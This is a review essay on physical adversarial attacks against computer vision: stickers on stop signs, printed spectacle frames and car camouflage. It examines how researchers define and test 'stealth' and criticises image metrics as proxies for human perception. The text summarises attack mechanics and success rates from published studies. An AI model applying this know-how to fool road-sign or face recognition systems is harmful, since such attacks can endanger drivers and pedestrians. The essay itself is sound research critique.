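# Measuring how noticeable physical adversarial attacks are to people

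## What it means for a physical attack to be stealthy

A physical adversarial artifact is a real object or surface pattern made to cause errors in a computer vision system, the software that labels or locates things in camera images. Examples include stickers on road signs, printed shirts, spectacle frames and car paint. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes patches, which are printed and fixed to one region of an object, from camouflage textures, which cover a whole surface such as a car body or a garment. Papers that present such artifacts often describe them as stealthy, meaning roughly that people will not notice them, suspect them or act on them. These are separate claims about human sight and judgement, and an artifact can satisfy some of them but not others.

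### How a printed pattern causes an error

A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A classifier multiplies those numbers by weights learned in training, adds up the results, and repeats this through many layers to produce a score for each possible label. It outputs the label with the highest score. A detector does similar arithmetic across the whole scene and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker raises the score of a wrong label. Against a detector, the attacker can instead lower an object's confidence score until the detector no longer returns a box for it.

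An attack can work with tiny changes to pixel values if it changes enough of them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for a single weighted sum. If the attacker adds a change η to the image and the weights are w, the output moves by wᵀη. If no pixel value may move by more than ε, the most damaging choice is η = ε·sign(w), which moves the output by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.01 and ε of 0.007, each value contributes only 0.00007, but together they move the output by about 10.5. In 2014, an ε of 0.007, equal to the smallest step an 8-bit image can store, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*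 (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) still described current networks as susceptible.

Spreading a small change over a whole picture requires access to the image file. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023), a physical attacker controls only things outside the system, such as the objects in front of the camera. The attacker can therefore change fewer pixels. Adversarial spectacle frames, for example, cover about 6.5% of a face image, according to *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020). If the effect of a change is proportional to its size and to the number of pixels it covers, each of those pixels has to change about fifteen times as much to match the effect of a change spread over the whole picture.

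In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) abandoned subtlety. They placed a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and the classifier VGG16 went from 97% confidence in "banana" to 99% confidence in "toaster". They argue that a classifier must assign one label to a scene containing several things, so it learns to detect the most salient item, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object.

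### Why the pattern usually has to be visible

Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras add noise and lose detail. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how much this weakens attacks by printing altered images and photographing them with a phone. They defined the destruction rate as the share of successful attack images that the classifier labelled correctly after this process. For the simplest attack, the rate was 12.5% when pixel values could change by up to 16 out of 255, and 61.1% when they could change by only 2. For a subtler attack, which built up its pattern in small increments, the rate was 72.2% even with the limit of 16.

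Another test applied single distortions to image files. Blur, noise and compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks, while changes in brightness or contrast undid far fewer. Outdoor light is a harsher test because it also adds shadow and glare.

Distance works much like blur, because a far object fills fewer pixels. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For one attack on a detector, the destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. However, the detector found only 28% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the 86% is based on few cases. For one attack on a sign classifier, the rate fell from 70% to 22% with distance, which Lu and colleagues attributed to the attack's coarser pattern.

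In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) stuck coarse, strong patterns of black and white rectangles on a real stop sign 76 cm high. Their classifier worked on images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so even when the sign filled the frame, each pixel covered about 2.4 cm of it and finer detail disappeared. The classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions tested, between 5 and 40 feet away, and in 28 of 33 video frames sampled from a moving car.

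The attack is somewhat weaker than those numbers suggest. Evtimov and colleagues cropped each image by hand so that the sign sat where the classifier expected it, and the success rate fell to 70% with looser random crops. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) added that several groups had found that such signs did not fool detectors, which are more common in self-driving cars than classifiers. By then, however, Evtimov and colleagues had reported an improved version that did fool detectors. Work on visible artifacts has continued. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) uses plain black or white stickers in the same place on every street sign, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a patch that a person wears to hide from a detector.

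*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) states that nobody can carry out attacks with tiny pixel changes in the physical world. Xu and colleagues did so with paper printouts. By including the real printer and camera in the calculation, they reduced a classifier's correct answers from five out of six to none, while changing pixel values by at most 4 on a 255-step scale. "Imperceptible" here refers to this cap on pixel changes. However, they used only six flat pictures, photographed by hand and carefully cropped, and the equivalent patches worked only in a driving simulator. The 2026 paper's claim is therefore too strong, but Xu and colleagues did not show that faint changes work on a road sign at driving distance.

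### Five claims and one stop sign

If most artifacts are visible, "stealthy" must usually mean something other than invisible. There are five things it could mean:

- Perceptibility: people cannot see that anything differs from the unaltered scene.
- Conspicuousness: people could see the change if they looked for it, but it does not draw the eye of someone who is not looking.
- Naturalness: people judge that the object looks the way such objects normally look.
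- Suspicion: people do not believe that someone put the thing there to cause harm, or that it needs a response.
- Correct reading: people still recognise the object for what it is, even though the machine does not.

People can plainly see the stickers on the stop sign. Evtimov and colleagues call them "visible, but inconspicuous", and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes stickers and scratches on signs as fully perceptible. *IAP* (2025), which presents a method for making patches that blend into the picture, comes closer to claiming true invisibility. Twenty-eight people with a machine learning background compared clean and altered images in pairs, and they picked out the altered one 4.2% of the time, against 94.5% for an older method.

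Researchers disagree about whether the sign is conspicuous. Evtimov and colleagues "believe" that it is not, because the stickers resemble common vandalism. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) calls the same kind of black and white sticker obvious and not stealthy enough. Neither judgement is based on observing people who were busy with another task. Both could be right, since a reader studying a figure in a paper knows where to look and a driver may not. But road authorities design stop signs to catch the eye, which counts somewhat against the attacker because drivers are supposed to look where the sticker is.

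Whether an attack looks natural depends on what counts as normal. A sign with stickers on it looks wrong beside a new sign but may look ordinary beside the signs that people actually pass. Evtimov and colleagues published photographs of real signs with graffiti on them, and *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) says that signs with scrawls and patches are common. Photographs show that such signs exist, but not how often a driver on a given road meets one or whether graffiti usually takes the form of neat black and white rectangles.

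A person can notice the stickers and find them odd without suspecting an attack. Brown and colleagues make this point about their own patch, which people might take for art. People would probably take the stickers on a stop sign for vandalism. This helps the attacker with drivers who ignore graffiti, but a road worker who has never heard of adversarial attacks may still peel the stickers off because a defaced stop sign needs cleaning.

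People most likely still read the sign correctly, since the stickers leave the red octagon and the word STOP in view, and a human driver would presumably stop. This separates an adversarial attack from covering the sign up, which would prevent both people and machines from reading it. Some attacks have the opposite requirement. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the goal is an image that a machine takes for a stop sign but people do not. In that study's survey of 121 people, 63% thought an image from an earlier attack, which included the word STOP, was likely to appear in daily life, a good score for naturalness. But on a separate question, 68% read it as a stop sign, so it failed as an attack of this type.

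Other papers use evidence of one property to claim another. *NaturalAE* (2020) presents its altered stop signs as both more imperceptible and more natural than earlier ones because the changes are smaller. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) treats a patch as inconspicuous if people would mistake it for a real scrawl, although a real scrawl can be very eye-catching. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) asked people whether images looked "natural and realistic" and reported the answers as stealthiness scores. In that survey, large, styled changes scored about as well as faint ones, which is a good reason to distinguish naturalness from perceptibility. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, found that 11 of 20 papers calling their attacks natural or stealthy had no experiment to support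 the claim.

### Who is looking

Each of the five claims needs an observer. The table gives the main candidates for the stop sign and for artifacts that people wear.

| Observer | Typical view | Task | What would spoil the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | A few seconds, from a moving car | Deciding whether to stop | Braking, or taking control from a driving system |
| Pedestrian or neighbour | A glance, but perhaps every day | Getting somewhere | Reporting the sign |
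| Security guard | Minutes, in person or on a monitor | Looking for things out of place | Stopping the person who wears the artifact |
| Maintenance crew | Arm's length, for as long as they like | Checking the condition of signs | Removing the stickers |
| Survey participant | Seconds or longer, at a screen | Answering a question about an image | Nothing; the answer is only a measurement |

A driver and a road worker see the same sign under very different conditions. Evtimov and colleagues started filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove at up to 20 miles an hour. At that top speed, a driver takes about eight and a half seconds to reach the sign. From 250 feet, the whole sign spans little more than half a degree of the visual field, roughly the width of the full moon. From five feet away, where a road worker might stand, it spans about 28 degrees. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019)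 criticises earlier artifacts for being apparent to people who inspect the object, which is true of the road worker but is little evidence of what a driver would notice.

Survey participants have an easier job than drivers do. The viewers that Li and colleagues recruited sat about 70 cm from a screen and looked at each simulated car for 2.5 seconds, and their only task was to judge how natural it looked. Even under these conditions, the ratings varied with the car's distance, the viewing angle and the light. Repeatedly looking for alterations can also make participants more suspicious than a driver would be. Some participants in the *IAP* study marked both images of a pair as altered, which the paper attributes to suspicion that built up over repeated comparisons.

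How noticeable an attack is also depends on place and occasion. *Invisible Mask* (2018) argues that adversarial spectacles arouse suspicion in people nearby, and that stickers on the face would be conspicuous except on Halloween. The paper is recommending a rival method, so it is weak evidence about spectacles, but its point about occasion applies generally. An attacker who wears the artifact may also be unable to keep people at a distance. The pedestrian patch from 2026 worked best when its wearer stood 1 to 1.5 metres from the camera, close enough for a guard beside the camera to examine the shirt.

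Stealth may matter little to some attackers because, as Brown and colleagues point out, many systems run with nobody checking their inputs. It may also limit how well an attack works, since *The Outline of Deception* (2025) finds that making sign patches more effective tends to make them conspicuous.

### Benign controls

The share of people who notice an attack means little without a benign control, which is a comparable harmless object or scene that researchers show to the same people under the same conditions. Suppose 30% of drivers say that something was odd about a stop sign with adversarial stickers. If 28% say the same about a stop sign with ordinary graffiti, the stickers are barely more noticeable than the graffiti. If only 3% do, the stickers are much more noticeable.

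As a control, Brown and colleagues inserted an ordinary picture of a toaster into images to see whether it would fool the classifier as well as their patch did, and it did much worse. Li and colleagues showed human viewers both clean cars and cars with harmless paintwork alongside the adversarial ones. A viewer who dislikes any decorated car will also mark down an adversarial one, and with only clean cars for comparison, that dislike would be mistaken for an effect of the attack. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) uses real, everyday stickers that are adversarial only because of how the attacker positions them, so the same sticker in a harmless position would be a nearly perfect control.

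The right control depends on the claim. To test perceptibility, researchers need the unaltered sign, so they can check whether people can tell it from the attacked one. The unaltered sign also gives a baseline for correct reading, since people sometimes misread ordinary signs. To test naturalness and suspicion, researchers also need signs with the wear, stickers and graffiti found on real streets. To test conspicuousness, harmless stickers used as a control should match the adversarial ones in size, contrast and position, or viewers may just be reacting to how much of the sign is covered.

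## Stealth claims made without a test

A benign control is useful only if researchers run a test, and many never do. Li and colleagues audited 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 (42%) described their attacks as natural or stealthy. Eleven of those 20 left the claim untested, and five tested it on people. Eleven of the 20 also argued that the artifact closely imitates a natural image, meaning an ordinary photograph or drawing. These groups overlap, since a paper can make that argument without running an experiment.

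Li and colleagues present their audit as a summary of the field rather than a contribution in its own right, and they took its scope from the survey by Wang and colleagues. Their supplement contains a table that gives a yes or no for each paper's claim and briefly describes any test. One column covers both naturalness and stealth, so a "yes" could refer to several different claims.

According to Li and colleagues, the five papers with human tests asked people quite different things. In the study for MeshAdv (2019), which alters three-dimensional objects, participants chose between an object's true class and the class that the attacker wanted a machine to report. This tests whether people recognize the object, not whether it looks natural to them. *Adversarial Camouflage* asked people to judge whether the results were natural or not. For DAS (2021), a camouflage texture for cars, participants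 sorted the results into eight categories, including "I cannot tell what it is", and scored their naturalness from 1 to 10. In another paper, people ranked patches by naturalness. For TnTs (2022), people picked the most natural patch from a set and, in a second study, compared adversarial patches with real images.

A score out of 10 cannot be converted into a ranking or a share of yes votes, so these results do not show which attack looks most natural. A ranking also does not show that the top-ranked patch looks natural, because it may only be the least odd of several odd patches. TnTs is the only one of the five for which the table mentions a comparison with real images.

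### Checking the count

Li and colleagues report that 7 of 22 papers from before 2020 made the claim, and 13 of 26 later papers did. They give these shares as 21% and 50% and call the change a rapid increase, but 7 of 22 is 32%. Their table also has 49 rows, not the 48 these counts add up to, and it lists two attacks, ShapeShifter and D2P, twice each. Removing the repeats leaves 47 papers. The claim appears in 7 of the 20 from before 2020 (35%) and 13 of the 27 from 2020 on (48%).

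At least one paper is in the wrong column. The table has a "no" for adversarial generative nets (AGN), a method for designing adversarial spectacles. But *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018), which presents AGN, lists inconspicuousness among its aims, meaning that the frames should not make onlookers suspicious, and reports a user study with 301 recruits that tested this. The survey that gave the audit its scope likewise describes the AGN frames as an attempt to improve on an earlier, conspicuous pair. The "no" for *Invisible Perturbations* (Sayles and colleagues, 2021) also looks doubtful, judging by the title alone.

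Correcting the AGN entry raises the share for the early papers to 8 of 20 (40%), compared with 48% for the later ones. With so few papers, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, so the audit is poor evidence that stealth claims have become more common. The correction also raises the number of papers with human tests from five to six.

The number of untested claims is uncertain too. The main paper gives it as 11, but the table lists tests for only six of the 20 papers, five with people and one with image metrics, which leaves 14. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. If AGN is added to the list, between 11 and 14 of 21 papers, or 52% to 67%, did not test their claims. Either count supports the main finding that most papers claiming naturalness or stealth had no experiment on it.

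### Graffiti, spectacles and small devices

An untested stealth claim can still be true, and authors usually give a reason for it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, a later version of the stop sign paper, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) use stickers that resemble graffiti. They hope that people will ignore the stickers as they would ordinary graffiti, which would let the attack "hide in the human psyche". All their experiments measure what classifiers do.

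Eykholt and colleagues' argument holds only if people take the stickers for graffiti, are used to graffiti on stop signs, and ignore it there. The first condition is less certain than it looks, because the stickers that worked best are not the ones that most resemble graffiti. Stickers forming the words LOVE and HATE made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label from 10 of 15 positions. Plain rectangles succeeded from all 15, and they themselves call that design "abstract art". A simple check would be to show passers-by the sign and ask what the marks are before mentioning attacks.

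In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues count an attack as inconspicuous if neither a bystander nor someone watching the camera feed notices that an attack is taking place. They computed a colour pattern, printed it on glossy paper and stuck it to the front of an ordinary pair of glasses frames. They argue that the wearer can plausibly deny an attack because glasses are a common accessory and natural to wear.

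The trouble is that spectacles are common and spectacles with this pattern are not. The argument works only if people judge the frames by their shape and pay little attention to the colouring. Sharif and colleagues tried to make the colouring more ordinary by penalising abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, since natural images mostly consist of smooth regions. For a pattern r, with pixel values r at row i and column j, the penalty is the total variation:

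TV(r) = Σ √((rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (rᵢ,ⱼ − rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A single flat colour scores zero and random speckle scores high, so a low score means only that a pattern is smooth. Many smooth patterns would look odd on a pair of glasses. When Sharif and colleagues tested this kind of pattern for the AGN paper, participants could tell it from real designs.

The AGN paper reports other rules of thumb that failed. Sharif and colleagues tried starting from a solid colour and adjusting it gradually. They also tried symmetric or repeating patterns, although real frames are not always symmetric. They eventually decided they had no way to define inconspicuousness mathematically, and they trained a network on pictures of real frames instead. Even in this paper, they did not test every claim on outsiders. Members of the team judged whether the sets of frames designed to work for many different wearers looked inconspicuous.

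Deniability also differs from going unnoticed. Sharif and colleagues imagine someone who wants privacy from face recognition in shops and can blame the system's failure on error or chance. That excuse may satisfy a shop assistant who sees only that the system failed, but it would be less convincing to a guard who examines the glasses and finds printed paper stuck to the front.

Other stealth claims rest on size. *Invisible Mask*, which describes an infrared attack on face recognition, calls the attack totally unobservable by people nearby, partly because the light is invisible and partly because the device is small. The invisible light is the better reason, because whether people see a small object depends on how close they are. An object one centimetre wide, seen from a metre away, fills as much of the visual field as the 76 cm stop sign does from 250 feet. People also tend to look at each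 other's faces, so they are more likely to notice a device worn there. Small size makes a device hard to notice only if people are far enough away or the device blends in with its surroundings.

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, one of the three wearers could not fool one of the face recognition networks with the standard eyeglass frames, which covered about 6% of the image. Larger frames, covering 10%, worked in 80% of his images. Sharif and colleagues describe the larger frames as more conspicuous, which is plausible, but they did not measure how conspicuous either pair was.

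### Natural images, logos and cartoons

Li and colleagues single out the argument that an attack is stealthy because it imitates a natural image, and they question whether just any natural image will do. Their table records no test for papers including UPC (2020), which constrains its camouflage to resemble a chosen picture, and LAP (2021), whose title describes patches that evade human eyes.

*Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* claims to guarantee visual realism by limiting how far a patch can differ from a real picture. The method starts from the picture x̄ and searches for a patch δ that fools the classifier while satisfying ‖δ − x̄‖ ≤ ε. With ε set to 16, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and a relative patch size of 0.3, the patches fooled each of four classifiers more than 90% of the time in digital tests.

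The limit keeps the patch close to its starting image. The same paper points out that earlier patches, including those by Brown and colleagues, had no such limit, so they could start as real images and still end up looking unrealistic. If ε is small, the finished patch should still look like the original picture. But the formula has no term for the object underneath, so it doesn't account for whether that picture looks normal on a traffic sign or a car door.

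To cover this gap, the paper adds that people will take the patch for a scrawl or a logo, since objects often carry them. That would have to be true of the particular object, and stop signs, unlike delivery vans, don't often carry logos. Even a patch that people take for a logo or a scrawl can still catch their eye.

Cartoons have a similar problem. Some participants who rated images of cars for Li and colleagues said that a picture of the cartoon character Pikachu was attached in a weird way, though they did not complain about the character itself.

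Authors also tend to judge each other's artifacts by eye. PS-GAN (2019) is one of the 20 papers that claimed naturalness or stealth, and the table records no test for it. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* describes PS-GAN's patches as still less realistic than real scrawls. Readers then have to choose between two opinions, each from a group promoting its own method.

### Would the picture look natural on a car?

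Li and colleagues tested part of the natural-image argument directly. They recruited 28 people on a university campus and split them into two groups of 14. Each person compared ten pictures in all 45 possible pairs, which gave 630 judgements per group. One group saw only the pictures and chose the more natural one in each pair. The other group saw the pictures and a car separately, and chose the picture that would look more natural attached to the car. A picture earned a point each time someone chose it.

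The top three pictures were a flower, a bird and a cat among people who judged the pictures alone, and a cat, a dog and Pikachu among people who had the car in mind. The bird's drop out of the top three is a problem for UPC, because Li and colleagues associate that attack with a bird picture. In interviews, participants who had to imagine the car said they thought more about what a picture meant, while those who judged it alone said they thought more about its structure.

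Li and colleagues report that the two groups differed significantly (p < .001) on a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in the other. This result is hard to interpret because they do not say which scores they compared. Each participant hands out exactly 45 points, so the average score per picture is 63 in both groups whatever people prefer. The change in the top three is easier to understand, although with 14 people in each group some of it could be chance.

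The study also has limits that no statistical test would fix. Participants saw each picture beside a car rather than on it, and people may be bad at imagining the combination. The wording of the question also changed when the car was present. All the pictures were harmless, so the results don't cover pictures that an attacker has distorted. Because participants only compared pictures with each other, Pikachu could rank third and still look out of place on a car door.

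Even so, the study weakens the argument that a natural picture makes a natural object. That argument assumes that people's opinion of a picture carries over to the object it is stuck on, but here their favourites changed once the pictures were on the object, even with no attack added. The separate image ratings that Li and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. Replacing the bird in UPC with a cat raised the attack's naturalness score by about 8%, though even the best-rated attack scored well below an unaltered car.

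### Papers since the audit

The newest papers in the audit date from 2022. Researchers have since tested some of their claims on people, as in the *IAP* comparison and the survey on fake stop signs, both from 2025, but they still ask participants different questions. Two examples are too few to show whether such tests have become more common, which would take a new audit.

Surveys of the field may also encourage researchers to skip the human test. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) defines imperceptibility as how difficult it is for people to detect a change, and calls it crucial for practical attacks. To evaluate it, the survey lists image quality scores, including peak signal-to-noise ratio and structural similarity. A computer calculates these scores from image files, so researchers can report them without asking anyone what they saw.

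## Image metrics used as stand-ins for human judgement

Full-reference image metrics, such as peak signal-to-noise ratio and structural similarity, compare an altered image with an unaltered version of the same image, while no-reference metrics score an image on its own. Both kinds take a fraction of a second to compute, but for physical artifacts their scores are a poor match for what people see or judge.

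### Distances between pixels

The simplest metrics add up differences in pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. If an image has n values and δᵢ is the change to the i-th one, the three common distances are:

L1 = Σ|δᵢ|

L2 = √(Σδᵢ²)

L∞ = max|δᵢ|

L1 is the total change in pixel values, L2 gives extra weight to large changes, and L∞ is the single largest change. The limit ε on how far any pixel value may move caps L∞. None of these distances depends on where the changes are. An attacker could scatter the same changes across a photograph or gather them into one square without altering any of the three distances, although the two pictures would look very different.

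In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) let four digital attacks change pixel values by up to 5% of the full range, an L∞ cap, and asked 127 people how altered the pictures looked. For one attack, 82% of answers were "not altered" or "slightly visible", compared with only 9% for another, which lays large squares over the picture. The attacks may not all have used their full allowance, so the total amount of change could differ between them. But papers often cite the cap itself as a guarantee of imperceptibility, and here the same cap allowed both near-invisible and obvious changes.

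Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change:

MSE = (1/n) Σδᵢ²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

PSNR is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher value means the images are more alike. Cutting the mean squared error to a tenth adds 10 dB.

### Structure, colour and network features

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, give the formula for two images x and y as:

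SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first brackets in the numerator and denominator compare brightness, and the second brackets compare contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1. Software usually computes SSIM in small windows across the picture and averages the results.

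CIEDE2000 measures colour difference. It first converts each colour into lightness (L), chroma (C, roughly how vivid the colour is) and hue (H). With its optional weights set to 1, the difference between two colours is:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

The S terms adjust for people being more sensitive to differences in some colours than in others, and R is a correction that matters mainly for blues. A difference of about 1 is close to the smallest that people can see between two flat colours side by side. Researchers average the differences over all pixels to score an image. That average ignores texture, although a colour shift that is obvious on a white wall may be hard to see in gravel.

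Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. Early layers of such a network respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger shapes. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives the formula as:

LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σₕ,w wₗ ‖φₗ(x)ₕ,w − φₗ(y)ₕ,w‖²

In this formula, φₗ is the normalised output of layer l, and Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that output. The weights wₗ come from training on human judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means no difference.

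No-reference metrics need only the altered image. BRISQUE and NIQE, two of the best known, rely on a statistical regularity of photographs. Both subtract the local average μ from each pixel's brightness I and divide by the local spread σ:

Î = (I − μ) / (σ + C)

In an undistorted photograph, a histogram of these values is roughly bell-shaped, and blur, noise or compression changes its shape. BRISQUE summarises the shape in 36 numbers and converts them into a score with a formula fitted to human ratings of picture quality. NIQE uses no ratings. It measures how far the image's statistics, with mean ν₁ and covariance Σ₁, lie from those of a collection of good photographs, ν₂ and Σ₂:

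NIQE = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)]

A lower score is better on both metrics. They measure the quality of a photograph, not the naturalness of the thing in it, so a sharp, well-exposed photograph of a car covered in cartoon faces could score very well.

### A patch on 2% of the picture

Suppose that a patch covers 2% of an image and changes every pixel value inside it by 100, enough to turn mid-grey almost white. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021) used patches of about this size that changed some pixel values by as much as 200, so the example is not extreme.

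| Measure | Whole image | Patch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average change | 2 | 100 |
| Mean squared error | 0.02 × 100² = 200 | 100² = 10,000 |
| PSNR | 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 200) = 25.1 dB | 10 · log₁₀(65,025 / 10,000) = 8.1 dB |
| Largest change (L∞) | 100 | 100 |

The unchanged 98% of the picture has no error but still counts in the average, which adds 17 dB to the PSNR however strong the patch is. Changing every pixel value by 16, a common limit in research on digital attacks, gives a PSNR of 24.0 dB. The glaring patch therefore gets a better score than a faint change spread over the whole picture.

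The score also depends on how the researcher frames the photograph. If a tighter crop makes the same patch fill 20% of the image, PSNR drops to 15.1 dB.

SSIM has the same weakness. If every window inside the patch scores 0 and every window outside it scores 1, the average is about 0.98. For comparison, the six methods that *Anti-I2V* (2026) tested for protecting photographs from AI video generators scored between 0.80 and 0.86. LPIPS also averages over positions, but each position in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image, so the dilution is harder to calculate. L∞ avoids this problem but doesn't account for the size of the changed area, so a single dot that changes by 100 scores the same as the whole patch.

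Researchers can fix the dilution by measuring only the patch. The *IAP* method for making blended patches does this with a weighted distance, where h and w are the patch's height and width:

D = (1/hw) Σ |x − x̂| / (σ + λ)

The sum covers only the pixels in the patch. The term σ measures how much neighbouring pixels in the original image vary, and λ is a small constant. A change counts for less in busy texture, where people find it harder to see. This metric measures perceptibility better, but like the others it needs an original image for comparison.

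### No matching photograph

A digital attack starts from an image file, so the original is available and lines up pixel for pixel with the altered version. With a real stop sign, a researcher has to photograph the sign, attach the sticker and photograph it again, and the light or camera position may change between shots. If every pixel value in the second photograph is 20 higher, PSNR falls to 22.1 dB, which is lower than the score for the glaring patch. Camera movement can lower PSNR even further. If a picture shows black and white stripes one pixel wide and the camera movement shifts the image by one pixel, every value changes by 255 and PSNR is 0 dB, although the two photographs look the same.

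Sometimes there is no original image to compare against. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) points this out for a digital attack that generates new pictures from a class label. For such an attack, full-reference metrics compare two different images of the same class. A car given an adversarial paint scheme at the factory would present the same problem, because researchers would have to use a different car as the reference.

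Even with a perfectly aligned reference, full-reference metrics measure only how much the scene has changed, and a harmless sticker changes it too. A parking permit and an adversarial patch of the same size and contrast could have identical PSNR scores, even if everyone ignores the permit and stares at the patch. A poor score is therefore no evidence that people would be suspicious, and it is weak evidence of how natural the object looks.

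### Checking metrics against ratings of cars

Li and colleagues compared these metrics with human judgement using their Physical Attack Naturalness (PAN) dataset, which has average naturalness ratings from people for 2,688 images of cars in a driving simulator. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two scores put the images in the same order. For N images, with v and p as an image's rank on each score, it is:

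1 − 6Σ(v − p)² / (N(N² − 1))

A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The table shows the results in four settings. The third column of numbers comes from the paper's supplement, where Li and colleagues retrained the adjustable metrics on six of the dataset's seven kinds of car and tested them on the seventh. They repeated this until they had tested on each kind.

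| Metric | Not trained on PAN | Trained on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on an unseen kind of car | Trained on PAN, tested on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| PSNR | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| LPIPS | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.27 |
| BRISQUE | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

SSIM and PSNR are fixed formulas, so training doesn't change their scores on the simulated cars. BRISQUE improved to 0.48 when its training included the same kinds of car as the test, but fell back to 0.06 on a kind absent from its training. This is a serious limitation because researchers most want a metric for judging new attacks.

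SSIM's 0.46 is the best result in the table that doesn't depend on having seen the same attacks before. If SSIM's scores and the human ratings are both roughly bell-shaped, this means SSIM would pick the image that people found more natural in about two out of three random pairs. A model that Li and colleagues built and trained on the ratings reached 0.75, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the weak results.

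Even the figure of 0.46 may overstate how well SSIM matches human judgement. Li and colleagues never state which reference image they used for the full-reference metrics, and they say that an exact reference is hard to get. An obvious candidate is the matching image of the unaltered car, since the simulator shows each kind of car in the same 384 combinations of angle, distance, light and background. If they used that image, the unaltered cars, a seventh of the dataset, were compared with themselves and got perfect scores.

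Unaltered cars also had much higher human ratings, averaging 3.93 out of 5, against 2.77 for the best-rated attack. If people had rated every unaltered car above every altered one, a metric that ranked the unaltered cars first and the rest in random order would reach a correlation of about 0.37. The ratings probably overlapped somewhat, so the correlation from this effect alone would be lower. Still, much of the apparent success of SSIM and PSNR could come from distinguishing altered cars from unaltered ones, with little ability to distinguish natural-looking attacks from odd ones.

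A lower LPIPS score means greater similarity, so agreement with human judgement should appear as a negative correlation unless the researchers reversed the sign, and Li and colleagues do not say whether they did. Under either convention, the correlation changed direction between the simulated cars and the real photographs, which show a toy car with printed patterns stuck to it. E-LPIPS, a variant meant to be harder to fool, changed even more, from 0.40 to −0.38. It is also less clear what served as the unaltered reference for the photographs, because a person with a phone can't repeat a view exactly, as a simulator can.

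Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that adversarial patterns disturb the network features LPIPS relies on, just as they disturb the network under attack. A simpler explanation is that LPIPS measures similarity, while people were judging naturalness. Li and colleagues advise against using SSIM or LPIPS to measure the naturalness of physical attacks, though they name SSIM as the best fallback for researchers who cannot use their model.

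### Metrics that give conflicting answers

Digital attacks should suit these metrics better, since the original image is always available. But in *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research to warn that automated metrics predict human perception poorly. They reviewed papers on attacks that make larger changes, such as recolouring objects, and found that several relied on metrics alone. When they tested six such attacks with human participants, none produced imperceptible images.

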